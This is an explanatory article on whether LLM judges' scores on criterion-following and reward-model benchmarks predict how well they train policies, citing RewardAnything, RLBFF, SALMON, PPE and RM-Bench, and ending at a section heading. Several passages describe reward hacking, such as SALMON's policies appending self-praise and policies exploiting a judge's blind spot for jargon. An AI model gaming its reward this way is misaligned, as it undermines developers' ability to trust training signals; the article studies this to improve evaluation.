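# Do criterion-following benchmark scores predict how well a judge works as a training reward?

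## What criterion-following benchmarks measure and how a judge's scores train a model

Criterion-following benchmarks test AI models that grade text by a written standard. Such a model, called a judge, reads a prompt and one or more responses and returns a score, a verdict or a choice. Developers of language models rely on judges to check things that no simple program can, such as whether an explanation suits a beginner, and they also train on the results. The language model they train or sample from is called the policy, and a judge serves as a reward model when its output is used to select responses or change the policy's weights.

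To test a judge on a benchmark, a developer runs it over a fixed set of responses and counts how often its judgments match the reference labels. Training a separate policy with every candidate judge takes far more compute. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RewardBench 2*, a general benchmark for reward models, that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model performs in use and so spare developers the full experiment. Whether high criterion-following scores predict that performance is an empirical question.

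### One prompt, one principle, two responses

Suppose a user asks, "Why is my bread so dense?" and the developer gives the judge the criterion "Explain without technical terms." A criterion is a natural-language statement of what a response should do. This one would suit thousands of other prompts, which makes it a principle. Principles in real benchmarks are similar. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 of them on topics such as tone and structure, and one is to favour clear, concise language with no jargon.

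The policy has produced two responses. Response A reads, "The dough probably had too little time to rise. Leave it until it has doubled in size, then bake it." Response B reads, "The dough was underproofed. Extend bulk fermentation until the volume has doubled, so that the gluten network can trap more gas." Both give the same advice. A is better under the principle, but a judge without the principle might reasonably prefer B because it also explains why a longer rise helps.

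A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, often with weights. A rubric for the bread question might require that the response name too short a rise as a likely cause (weight 3), say how to tell when the dough has risen enough (weight 2) and use no technical terms (weight 1). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the verdicts into one reward with a weighted average:

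$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The value of $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. Response A meets all three criteria and earns 6/6, or 1. Response B fails the last one and earns 5/6, about 0.83. With equal weights, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), B would earn 0.67, and the gap between the two responses would double. The verdicts are the same under both weightings, so a benchmark that scores only verdicts would give the judge the same score.

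Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric at once and return a single rating from 1 to 10. That reward produced their strongest policies overall, so a reward need not be a sum of verdicts on individual criteria. When a model writes the rubric, its rubric fidelity is how closely that rubric matches the one an expert would write for the same prompt. A judge can apply a poor rubric without error, and a benchmark that supplies the criteria doesn't test whether a model can write a good one.

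### How a benchmark marks the judge

In the pairwise format, the judge receives the prompt, the principle and both responses. The reference label marks A as better, and the judge gets the point if it picks A, or if it scores the responses separately and gives A the higher score. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right. Guessing yields 50%, or 25% in RewardBench 2, which sets one correct response among four. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that a pairwise choice collapses all the criteria into one comparison. A judge that picks A because it is shorter gets the same point as one that picks A because B contains jargon.

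Alternatively, a benchmark can ask the judge for a yes/no verdict on each criterion. For example, given response B and the criterion "uses no technical terms", the judge should answer no. Criterion agreement is how often these verdicts match the reference verdicts. *ProfBench* (2025) doesn't show the judge even the prompt, because its criteria are meant to make sense on their own, and it lowers the judge's score if the judge is systematically more lenient or harsher with some models' responses. *RubricEval* (2026) has 3,486 items of this kind. GPT-4o, an older model that many instruction-following benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 55.97% on its hard subset.

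The percentage of labels a judge matches can overstate its ability when most criteria are satisfied. In Wen, Niu and colleagues' *IF-RewardBench* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark, the responses satisfy 74.6% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would match about three-quarters of the labels without finding any violations. Wen and colleagues therefore compute two F1 scores. The one for violations combines how often the judge is right when it reports a violation with the share of real violations it finds, and the other does the same for satisfied criteria. Their best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.909 on satisfied criteria but 0.681 on violations.

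A ranking needs more responses, so suppose response C reads: "Maybe the flour was bad. Try another brand." It uses plain words but meets neither of the other criteria. The correct order under the weighted rubric is A, B, C. The usual measure of agreement with that order is Kendall's correlation, which in its simplest form is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A judge that returned A, C, B would have two pairs right and one wrong, for a score of 0.33.

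Benchmark designers must choose how to set the reference order. Without weights on the criteria, it is unclear whether B, which meets two criteria, is better than C, which meets the one that B fails. Wen and colleagues record a preference only where one response meets every criterion that the other meets and at least one more. They would rank A above B and C but leave B and C unranked. For their benchmark, RABench, Yu and colleagues had ten language models answer each prompt under instructions to follow the principle. Four strong models then scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm extracted the longest ordering that enough of the four supported. Two human annotators had to approve each of these AI-generated rankings, which left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

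These formats test different parts of what a rubric reward requires. Xie and colleagues reviewed nine existing resources and found none that combined explicit criteria, several responses to the same prompt, a label for each response on each criterion, and weighted scores. They built two datasets to fill this gap.

### From scores to a better response or a trained policy

The simplest way to use the judge is best-of-n. The policy generates n responses to the bread question, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so the ranking of the rest doesn't matter. The policy's weights don't change, so it cannot adapt to the judge's errors, although a larger n makes it more likely that some response gets an undeserved top score. Ties can do as much damage as errors. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example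 of four responses whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would pick the first, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality falls to about 0.74.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the weights, using fixed pairs of better and worse responses. A common recipe is to sample several responses per prompt, have the judge score them, and keep the best and the worst. Training then raises the policy's probability of producing the better response relative to the worse. From A, B and C, only the pair "A over C" survives; the score of B disappears, and so does the size of the gap. If the judge wrongly put C on top, the policy would learn from that mistake. But it would earn nothing for new responses that exploit the same weakness, because the judge finished its work before training began. (A developer can sample fresh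 pairs from the trained policy and repeat the process, which weakens this protection.)

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and under both the judge keeps scoring throughout training. The policy responds to a prompt, the judge scores the response, the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well, and the next batch comes from the altered policy. Responses sampled from the policy during its own training are on-policy responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

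$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the judge's average score for the policy's responses. The second penalizes the policy $\pi$ for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started as, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

PPO compares each score with a learned estimate of the expected reward. GRPO instead compares the scores of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt, so it needs no such estimate. Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge gives A, B and C their rubric scores of 1, 0.83 and 0.17, the results are about +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39. Every score therefore affects training, which makes A more likely and C less likely. It also makes B more likely,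 including its jargon, because B scored above the average. If the judge had given all three the same score, the prompt would have contributed nothing. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore makes it a design rule that rewards must differ whenever the responses differ in quality.

Under PPO and GRPO, the policy can adapt to the judge's errors. Suppose the judge does not recognize "underproofed" as a technical term. Responses with that word get full marks, become more frequent, and get full marks again. Training this way assumes that a higher reward from the judge means the response fulfils the rubric better, which *MetaRubric* (2026) states explicitly and sets out to test. When that assumption fails, the result can be reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or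 falls.

### What it means for a benchmark to predict

A single judge with a high benchmark score that trains a good policy is weak evidence that the scores predict training results, since a worse judge might have trained the same policy. Researchers therefore need to compare several judges. They record each judge's benchmark score, use each judge in the same way with the same starting policy, and then measure downstream policy quality, meaning the quality of the selected or trained model's responses as assessed by something other than the training reward. Human raters or an exam with known answers can provide this assessment, but the judge's own scores cannot, because a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would do well on them.

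Two statistics summarize the comparison. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired numbers fall along a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so that only the order of the judges counts. Take four invented judges:

| Judge | Benchmark accuracy (%) | Downstream policy quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
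| 2 | 70 | 42 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 44 |

The Spearman correlation is high, at 0.8, and the Pearson correlation is 0.42. A developer who chose the judge with the best benchmark score would still get the policy that scores 44 instead of the one that scores 60. If judges 3 and 4 swapped policies, Spearman would rise to 1 and Pearson to 0.88. With only four judges, their policies could finish in 24 orders, and four of those give a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high one time in six.

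Some audits correlate a judge's scores with reference scores over a large pool of responses to many prompts, which can also mislead about how useful the judge is, even for best-of-n. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Over the whole pool, its scores correlated moderately with the reference scores (0.47), but picking its highest-scored response to each prompt captured just 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. Much of the agreement was about which prompts had better responses on average, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. With each prompt's average removed, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied in roughly two-thirds of comparisons.

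The format made a large difference. On 7,000 pairs of responses, GPT-5 recovered 61% of the possible gain when Landesberg asked it to choose between the two responses, but only 21% when it scored them separately. About 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates the totals. Landesberg tested judgments of overall quality, without written criteria, and trained no policy. The result still gives a reason to doubt that a judge's benchmark score in one format carries over to uses that query the judge in another.

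Even where the formats match, benchmark scores may be a poor guide to training because the benchmark's responses come from other models (ten in RABench, sixteen in IF-RewardBench). In reinforcement learning, the judge scores only the responses that the model being trained gives to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on other prompts or responses may be misleading.

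A correct ordering is also weak evidence that the scores are useful for training. A judge can rank every pair correctly while giving almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that such low reward variance makes reinforcement learning slow, no matter how accurate the judge is. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal.

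Finally, a response can satisfy its criteria and still be bad. If "for six hours" were added to the end of response A, it would still meet all three criteria in the bread rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that using one generic list of criteria for every prompt trained weaker policies than using prompt-specific rubrics, which they attributed to requirements and common mistakes that the generic list missed. Benchmark builders may also remove cases where the response that breaks a criterion is better in other ways. Wen and colleagues' annotators discarded pairs in which that response had better style or writing quality, but a policy in training will still produce such pairs.

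## Policies trained under a stated principle: RewardAnything and RLBFF

Researchers were training policies with judges that take written principles as input almost two years before RABench. At the time, a reward model usually learned a single standard for good responses from preference data, and when a policy learned to exploit it, developers collected new human preferences and retrained the reward model. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a reward model that takes a list of principles as part of its input, so developers could change the reward by editing the principles.

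To make training data, they sampled two responses to each prompt from a language model and had the same model choose between them under each principle. They also wrote an opposite for every principle. For example, the opposite of being concise was to avoid answering the question. The reward model then trained on random mixtures of principles, some of them reversed, and the label came from the principle in the mixture that separated the two responses most sharply. Because of the reversals, the reward model could not predict the label from general quality alone.

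In early PPO runs, policies learned to exploit this judge too. They ended responses by praising themselves, gave high-level advice instead of solutions, and added extra lessons to solved maths problems. Without changing the judge's weights, Sun and colleagues added a written prohibition against each habit. To test the effect on the judge, they inserted a sentence of self-praise into a standard set of helpfulness comparisons. Under ordinary helpfulness principles, the judge got 17.3% of these right, far worse than guessing. With the prohibitions, it got 89.8% right, and its accuracy on the unaltered comparisons fell only slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%. They report that the prohibitions were also markedly effective in training, but these percentages measure only the judge's accuracy.

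They also trained three policies from one base model, LLaMA-2-70b, with the same judge and different principles, and then gave each policy multiple-choice questions about helpful, harmless and honest behaviour:

| Principles given to the judge | Helpful questions | Harmless questions | Honest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Helpful | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
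| Harmless | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Honest | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Each policy scored highest, or tied for highest, on the quality its principles described. The policies differed by a few points after only 20 to 50 PPO steps, on a test that had them choose an answer rather than write one. The honesty principles also raised the helpfulness score as much as the helpfulness principles did.

### RewardAnything and RABench

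SALMON's judge scores one response at a time, whereas Yu and colleagues' judge, RewardAnything, takes the principle, the prompt and a set of responses in one call. It writes out its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5, and ranks them. This saves a lot of computation in GRPO, where comparing a group of ten responses pair by pair can take 45 calls.

In one RewardAnything example, the principle calls for gentle teasing and the user asks for the perfect strategy to steal a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 5 points to a playful response with a clear warning, 4 to a playful one that steered the user towards legal options, 2 to one that opened playfully and then listed tools for the job, and 1 to a serious refusal. A judge of general quality would probably have scored the serious refusal much higher. But RewardAnything's scores don't measure adherence alone, because its instructions define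 a 5 as perfect adherence plus excellent quality and prohibit endorsing harmful content.

Yu and colleagues trained the judge itself with GRPO, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B. The reward depended mostly on agreement with reference scores and rankings, and it penalized the judge more for swapping two responses of very different quality than for swapping two similar ones. The training data contained about 4,000 rankings covering 150 of their 200 principles. RABench uses the other 50 principles, with prompts from the general benchmark RewardBench, so a judge cannot do well on it by memorizing the training principles.

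The labels are less independent than the principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the responses for RABench, and the training rankings came from a similar procedure without the human check. RewardAnything's score may therefore partly reflect how well it learned its labellers' preferences. In the human check, annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a ranking was valid, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.57. In the published algorithm, responses outside the ordering that enough labellers supported go to the bottom of the ranking, so a response can rank low because the labellers disagreed about it.

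RewardAnything reached a preference accuracy of 81.9% on RABench, up from 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before training. Two of the labellers, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 82.5% and 72.8% respectively. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model, scored 63.0%. The gap between RewardAnything and Skywork looks larger in Kendall's correlation, at 0.65 and 0.26 respectively.

For the policy experiment, Yu and colleagues wrote a new safety principle with several ranked goals. The policy should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and, when it had to refuse, do so gently and offer an alternative. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from a safety dataset, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They trained a second copy on the same prompts with the same settings, but used Skywork as the judge.

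RewardAnything tested the trained policies on XSTest and MT-Bench. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. The policy trained with RewardAnything wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original Qwen3-8B or the policy trained with Skywork. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals were warm and offered an alternative. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn questions, used here to measure text quality by having GPT-4.1 choose between pairs of responses. The policy trained with RewardAnything beat both of the others by a clear margin.

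This is decent evidence that RewardAnything works as a training reward. Yu and colleagues needed no new preference data, and the policy changed in ways that the principle described. The result is also mildly encouraging for RABench. Yu and colleagues had picked Skywork because it led the safety portion of RM-Bench, a general reward-model benchmark, where it scored 96.0% to RewardAnything's 90.2%. On RABench's safety prompts, RewardAnything scored 84.4% and Skywork 67.6%. RewardAnything trained the better policy, so the RABench safety scores matched the training result and the RM-Bench safety scores did not. However, RewardAnything also scored well above Skywork on RM-Bench as a whole, so RABench was not the only benchmark on which the better judge scored higher.

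But the two judges differ in many ways. RewardAnything reasons before it scores and sees the whole group of responses, while Skywork scores each response separately, without reasoning first. RewardAnything also had a description of the behaviour that Yu and colleagues would look for. Any of these differences could have produced the better policy. GPT-4.1 judged the MT-Bench comparison, and its preferences had also helped shape the reference labels, so that result is not fully independent of the reward.

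### RLBFF and PrincipleBench

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took their principles from people's comments on responses. They started with a public dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three written comments on each response. A language model read every comment, listed the principles behind it, and marked each one as satisfied, not satisfied or partly satisfied. For example, if someone praises a code fix but regrets the lack of inline comments, the principle "includes inline comments" is marked as not satisfied.

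The model had to quote the words that supported each principle, and Wang and colleagues discarded principles whose quotation did not match the comment. They also dropped partly satisfied principles, because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator's comment on the response contained a similar one. This reduced about 1.2 million principles to roughly 100,000, and merging duplicates across annotators left 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of cases.

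The judge learns to answer yes or no, given a prompt, a response and one principle. Its reward comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

If the judge assigns 90% probability to yes and 10% to no, the reward is about 2.2. At 99% and 1%, it is about 4.6. Two responses that both satisfy the principle can therefore earn different rewards, and GRPO can learn from the difference.

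Wang and colleagues built two judges this way. The ScalarRM, based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answers immediately. The GenRM, based on Qwen3-32B, reasons step by step first, which makes it about a hundred times slower. They mainly compared both with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on similar data, with the same prompts and responses. A Bradley-Terry model learns from people's choices between two responses and never sees a principle.

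To test whether judges follow principles, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench from unpublished human annotations. Three annotators had answered the same yes/no questions about each response, such as whether it contained incorrect information or repeated itself. The benchmark keeps a label only if all three agreed, and a pair only if one response satisfied the principle and the other did not. That left 487 samples across general chat, science, code and other languages. The labels are better grounded than RABench's because people supplied them, but they cover only seven principles.

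The ScalarRM scored 91.6%, the Bradley-Terry model 89.5% and the GenRM 83.8%. The Bradley-Terry model had no principle to follow, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a judge follows principles. It probably scored well because the seven principles (clarity, accuracy, relevance, no repetition, the right language, essential information and meeting the prompt's requirements) are things people want from nearly every response. A judge with good general taste will usually pick the more accurate response even when it isn't told to. A principle such as "Explain without technical terms" is harder for such a judge, because general taste may favour the response with the jargon.

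The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for RewardAnything. It beat every conventional reward model in RABench's results, but on PrincipleBench it scored 73.5%, below all the conventional ones that Wang and colleagues tested. Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. PrincipleBench requires a judge that compares responses to be right in both orders, a requirement that doesn't apply to judges that score each response separately. On JudgeBench, which mostly tests factual and logical correctness, Wang and colleagues found that RewardAnything scored 77.1% with the better response first and 65.1% with it second. A developer who reports a judge's criterion-following ability as one number therefore needs to say which benchmark and format produced it.

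For policy training, Wang and colleagues chose the GenRM, the weakest of their three on PrincipleBench, because it was the best on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on four responses per prompt. The policy didn't see any principle. The GenRM scored each response on whichever principle the data attached to that prompt. They also trained the same policy with the Bradley-Terry model, and in an appendix they report a run with the ScalarRM on a different starting policy. The table gives each policy's results before and after training:

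| Judge | PrincipleBench (%) | Starting policy | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRM | 83.8 | Qwen3-32B | 9.38 → 9.50 | 44.0 → 55.6 | 67.57 → 70.33 |
| Bradley-Terry | 89.5 | Qwen3-32B | 9.38 → 9.45 | 44.0 → 47.5 | 67.57 → 67.38 |
| ScalarRM | 91.6 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8.29 → 9.17 | 5.7 → 11.9 | 52.5 → 59.2 |

Arena Hard v2 has 500 difficult questions, mostly on code and mathematics, and WildBench has 1,024 prompts from real users. Language models grade both. The GenRM's advantage over the Bradley-Terry model on Arena Hard is about 8 points, and each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±1.5 points. Those intervals do not include variation between training runs, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. On MT-Bench the difference is negligible.

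### One agreement and one reversal

Training with RewardAnything and with the GenRM improved the policy, so both judges work as training rewards. These results don't show whether the judges' benchmark scores predicted the improvement, because that would require comparing judges whose scores differ.

Yu and colleagues used two such judges as training rewards. The judges scored 81.9% and 63.0% on RABench, and the higher-scoring one produced the better policy. Wang and colleagues used three judges, but only two of the policies started from the same model. Of those two judges, the one with the lower PrincipleBench score produced the better policy. The third, the ScalarRM, isn't directly comparable because its policy started from a much weaker model. That policy gained more than the GenRM's on MT-Bench and WildBench and less on Arena Hard, but it is unknown how much of the difference is due to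 the judge.

A correlation over two judges is always 1 or −1 unless they tie, so computing one for each experiment would add nothing. RewardAnything's would be 1 and RLBFF's would be −1. Pooling the experiments wouldn't help, because their benchmarks, policies and outcomes all differ. If criterion-following scores were unrelated to training value, each pair of judges would still come out in the predicted order half the time. One agreement and one reversal would therefore be unsurprising whether the scores had no predictive value or a modest amount.

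The reversal is also weaker evidence against criterion-following benchmarks than it first appears. Both judges scored each response separately, so position bias doesn't explain it, but the judges differ in other ways. For instance, the GenRM reasons, and it took 512 node-hours to train (a node here has eight H100 processors), compared with 30 for the Bradley-Terry model. More importantly, Wang and colleagues tested the trained policies only for general quality. They did not measure whether the policies' responses had become clearer or less repetitive, which PrincipleBench scores would most naturally predict.

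Wang and colleagues explain the reversal on PrincipleBench by arguing that the popular policy benchmarks mainly reward correct responses. They therefore gave priority to RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which also focus on correctness and, they say, better predict how well trained policies perform. The GenRM beat the Bradley-Terry model on both, with 86.2% against 78.5% on RM-Bench and 81.4% against 68.9% on JudgeBench. The explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a benchmark's value depends on whether it tests the same quality as the final evaluation. But the evidence for it comes from the same two policies that produced the reversal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks built on other principles might be more informative in some areas, such as character roleplay, and they leave those to future work.

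Yu and colleagues already had the judges for a larger comparison. Besides the finished RewardAnything, they measured seven variants on RABench, including the untrained Qwen3-8B, a version trained by imitation and a version that skipped the reasoning. The variants scored between 62.3% and 78.5%. Because they shared a base model, comparing policies trained with them would have removed several of the differences between RewardAnything and Skywork, but Yu and colleagues report no such policies. These comparisons are probably rare because they take so much compute. Wang and colleagues' policy run with the GenRM took 864 node-hours.

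### Did the principle cause the change?

Neither RewardAnything nor RLBFF trained another policy with the same judge under a contrasting principle. RewardAnything used only one principle, and RLBFF used more than a thousand in a single run, each attached to the prompts where it had come up. The policies may therefore have improved because the judges are good at assessing responses in general, and the text of the principle may have had little effect.

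The policy trained with RewardAnything gave more refusals that offered an alternative, which suggests that the principle had an effect, since it specifically included this behavior. The rise in MT-Bench quality is harder to attribute to the principle because the judge's standing instructions reward excellent quality under any principle. The principle's wording does affect the judge. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a correct but short response is paired with a wrong but detailed one, RewardAnything scored 82.5% when told to consider only accuracy and did notably worse when told to weigh length and accuracy equally. Yu and colleagues did not test whether policies trained under those two instructions would differ in the same way.

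The performance of RLBFF's judges also depends on the principle they are given. When Wang and colleagues gave the ScalarRM "accuracy of information" for every task instead of a principle chosen for each category, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%. But the principle they chose for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", and the GenRM still got 85.7% of them right. Checking for ethical compliance can hardly explain that result. The judge seems to use a good deal of general judgment whatever principle it is given, which could also have driven the policy's gains.

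SALMON compared policies trained under different principles, which neither later experiment did. On helpfulness comparisons, the judge was right 72.1% of the time under helpful principles and 59.2% under safety principles, and the policies trained under helpful and harmless principles scored 0.92 and 0.86 on the helpful questions. On harmlessness, the judge was right 64.1% of the time under helpful principles and 71.2% under safety principles, and the policies scored 0.88 and 0.93. In both cases, the principles that made the judge more accurate also produced the higher-scoring policy. This suggests that the text given to a judge can steer a policy, at least slightly. The result doesn't help a developer choose between judges, because SALMON changed the principles and kept the judge the same.

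## General reward-model benchmarks checked against tuned policies: PPE and RewardBench 2

General reward-model benchmarks mostly give the judge no written criterion. The judge sees a prompt and some responses and has to pick the one that people preferred or the one that is correct. Their results therefore bear on criterion-following only by analogy. They are still worth studying because researchers have trained many more policies to check them. RewardAnything and RLBFF each compared two judges on the same starting policy, while the studies below compared up to seventeen.

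General reward-model benchmarks most resemble criterion-following benchmarks when the prompt itself contains a checkable instruction. RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts with instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and uses code to verify which responses complied. The reward model with the highest overall score, 84.1%, scored only 66.3% on these prompts. A reward model can therefore score well overall and still be weak at checking explicit instructions.

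### Early results: noisy labels and style

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, set up an artificial experiment with a known true standard. (Their first author is not the Wen of IF-RewardBench.) They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each, then trained a policy with each model. They treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect judges, which gave 90 comparisons from ten policies. For each comparison, they measured both policies' improvement on the true standard and divided the improvement of the policy trained with the imperfect judge by that of the policy trained directly on the standard.

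Accuracy on RewardBench had a Pearson correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Wen, Lou and colleagues call the relation weak, mainly because judges with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. They also tested choosing the most accurate judge, scoring the choice 1 if its policy ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Under PPO the average score was 0.52, compared with an expected 0.31 for picking one of nine judges at random. Choosing by accuracy was therefore better than chance, but it often missed the best judge.

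Their explanation starts from a simple model of a judge's errors. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent random noise:

$$r = r^* + z$$

If both terms are normally distributed, the share of an apparent improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of true quality and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, the judge gets 75% of random pairs right and half of any apparent improvement is real. Under this model, two judges with the same accuracy would be equally useful.

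The experiment didn't support this. As best-of-n selection became stronger, true quality held up for some pairs of judge and standard but fell for others with similar accuracy. Quality would fall if a judge consistently overrated a certain kind of response, because stronger selection would then pick more responses of that kind.

The study also tested which benchmark responses make accuracy more predictive. For PPO, accuracy predicted best when the better response ranked near the top under the true standard and the worse one ranked in the middle. For best-of-n, it predicted best when the better response ranked in the middle and the worse one ranked low. PPO changes the policy more, so the judge has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

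Using responses from the policy itself instead of other models made no consistent difference. The Spearman correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n, from 0.75 to 0.64. This suggests that, at least in this setting, benchmarks built from other models' responses need not be poor guides. The setting is narrow, though, because the judges differed only in how many training labels were reversed, and the ground truth came from another reward model of the same kind.

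*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for a specific flaw in reward models, a preference for long and well-formatted text. Each correct and incorrect response is written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on pairs in which the incorrect response has the richer style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall at the time, scored 46.6% on these pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

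The test connecting the benchmark to training used four existing reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the PPO policies trained with them. The reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat had policies that depended less on length and formatting for their results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. This result is appealing because it links a particular skill in the judge to the same quality in the policy, but it rests on only four policies.

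Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Those p-values are consistent with twelve data points, presumably three areas for each of the four policies. Results from the same policy aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but accuracy on same-style pairs for code, because code responses tend to share a style. Choosing a different measure for each area still makes it easier to find a correlation.

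### PPE: nine reward models and 12,190 votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 human choices between responses from 20 language models, collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each.

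Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models and used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each prompt, the reward model's top-ranked response became the preferred response in the training pair, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The random places were the same for all nine reward models, so the training pairs differed only because the reward models ranked the responses differently.

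Over six days, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained policies and three untouched models. Frick and colleagues turned the votes into Arena scores, which rise as a model wins more comparisons. The starting policy scored 1178. The table sets the nine results beside two measures of each reward model on PPE's hard prompts:

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Arena score of trained policy |
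|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |

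Four of the nine policies did no better than the model they started from. The policy trained with Nemotron, by far the largest reward model, scored lowest. But the differences are modest. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, and on the usual Arena scale the top policy would beat the bottom one in about 56% of votes.

Accuracy in the table is the share of human choices that the reward model matches. Rank correlation compares two rankings of the 20 language models, one based on the reward model's choices and one on people's. A reward model can have a high rank correlation while getting many individual pairs wrong, because its errors average out over thousands of comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy and the highest rank correlation in the table, and the policy tuned with it was among the worst. Across the nine rows, the Pearson correlation with the Arena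 score is 0.71 for accuracy and −0.05 for rank correlation.

The pattern was similar over the whole benchmark. Of the seven measures that Frick and colleagues tried on the human preference data, accuracy was the best predictor. They attribute this to accuracy measuring performance on individual pairs, while the other measures combine many pairs first. The ability to rank whole models is also irrelevant in DPO, because all 16 responses come from one policy. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the same team suggests using accuracy to pick a judge for training and rank correlation to pick one for comparing models.

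Accuracy on human preferences also predicted the final votes better than accuracy on the tests with checkable answers did. This is unsurprising, since those votes measured human preference too. The benchmark's preferences, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Because the benchmark matched the outcome so closely, a developer who cares about something other than Arena votes should expect a weaker relation.

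### Why the weakest domain predicted better than the average

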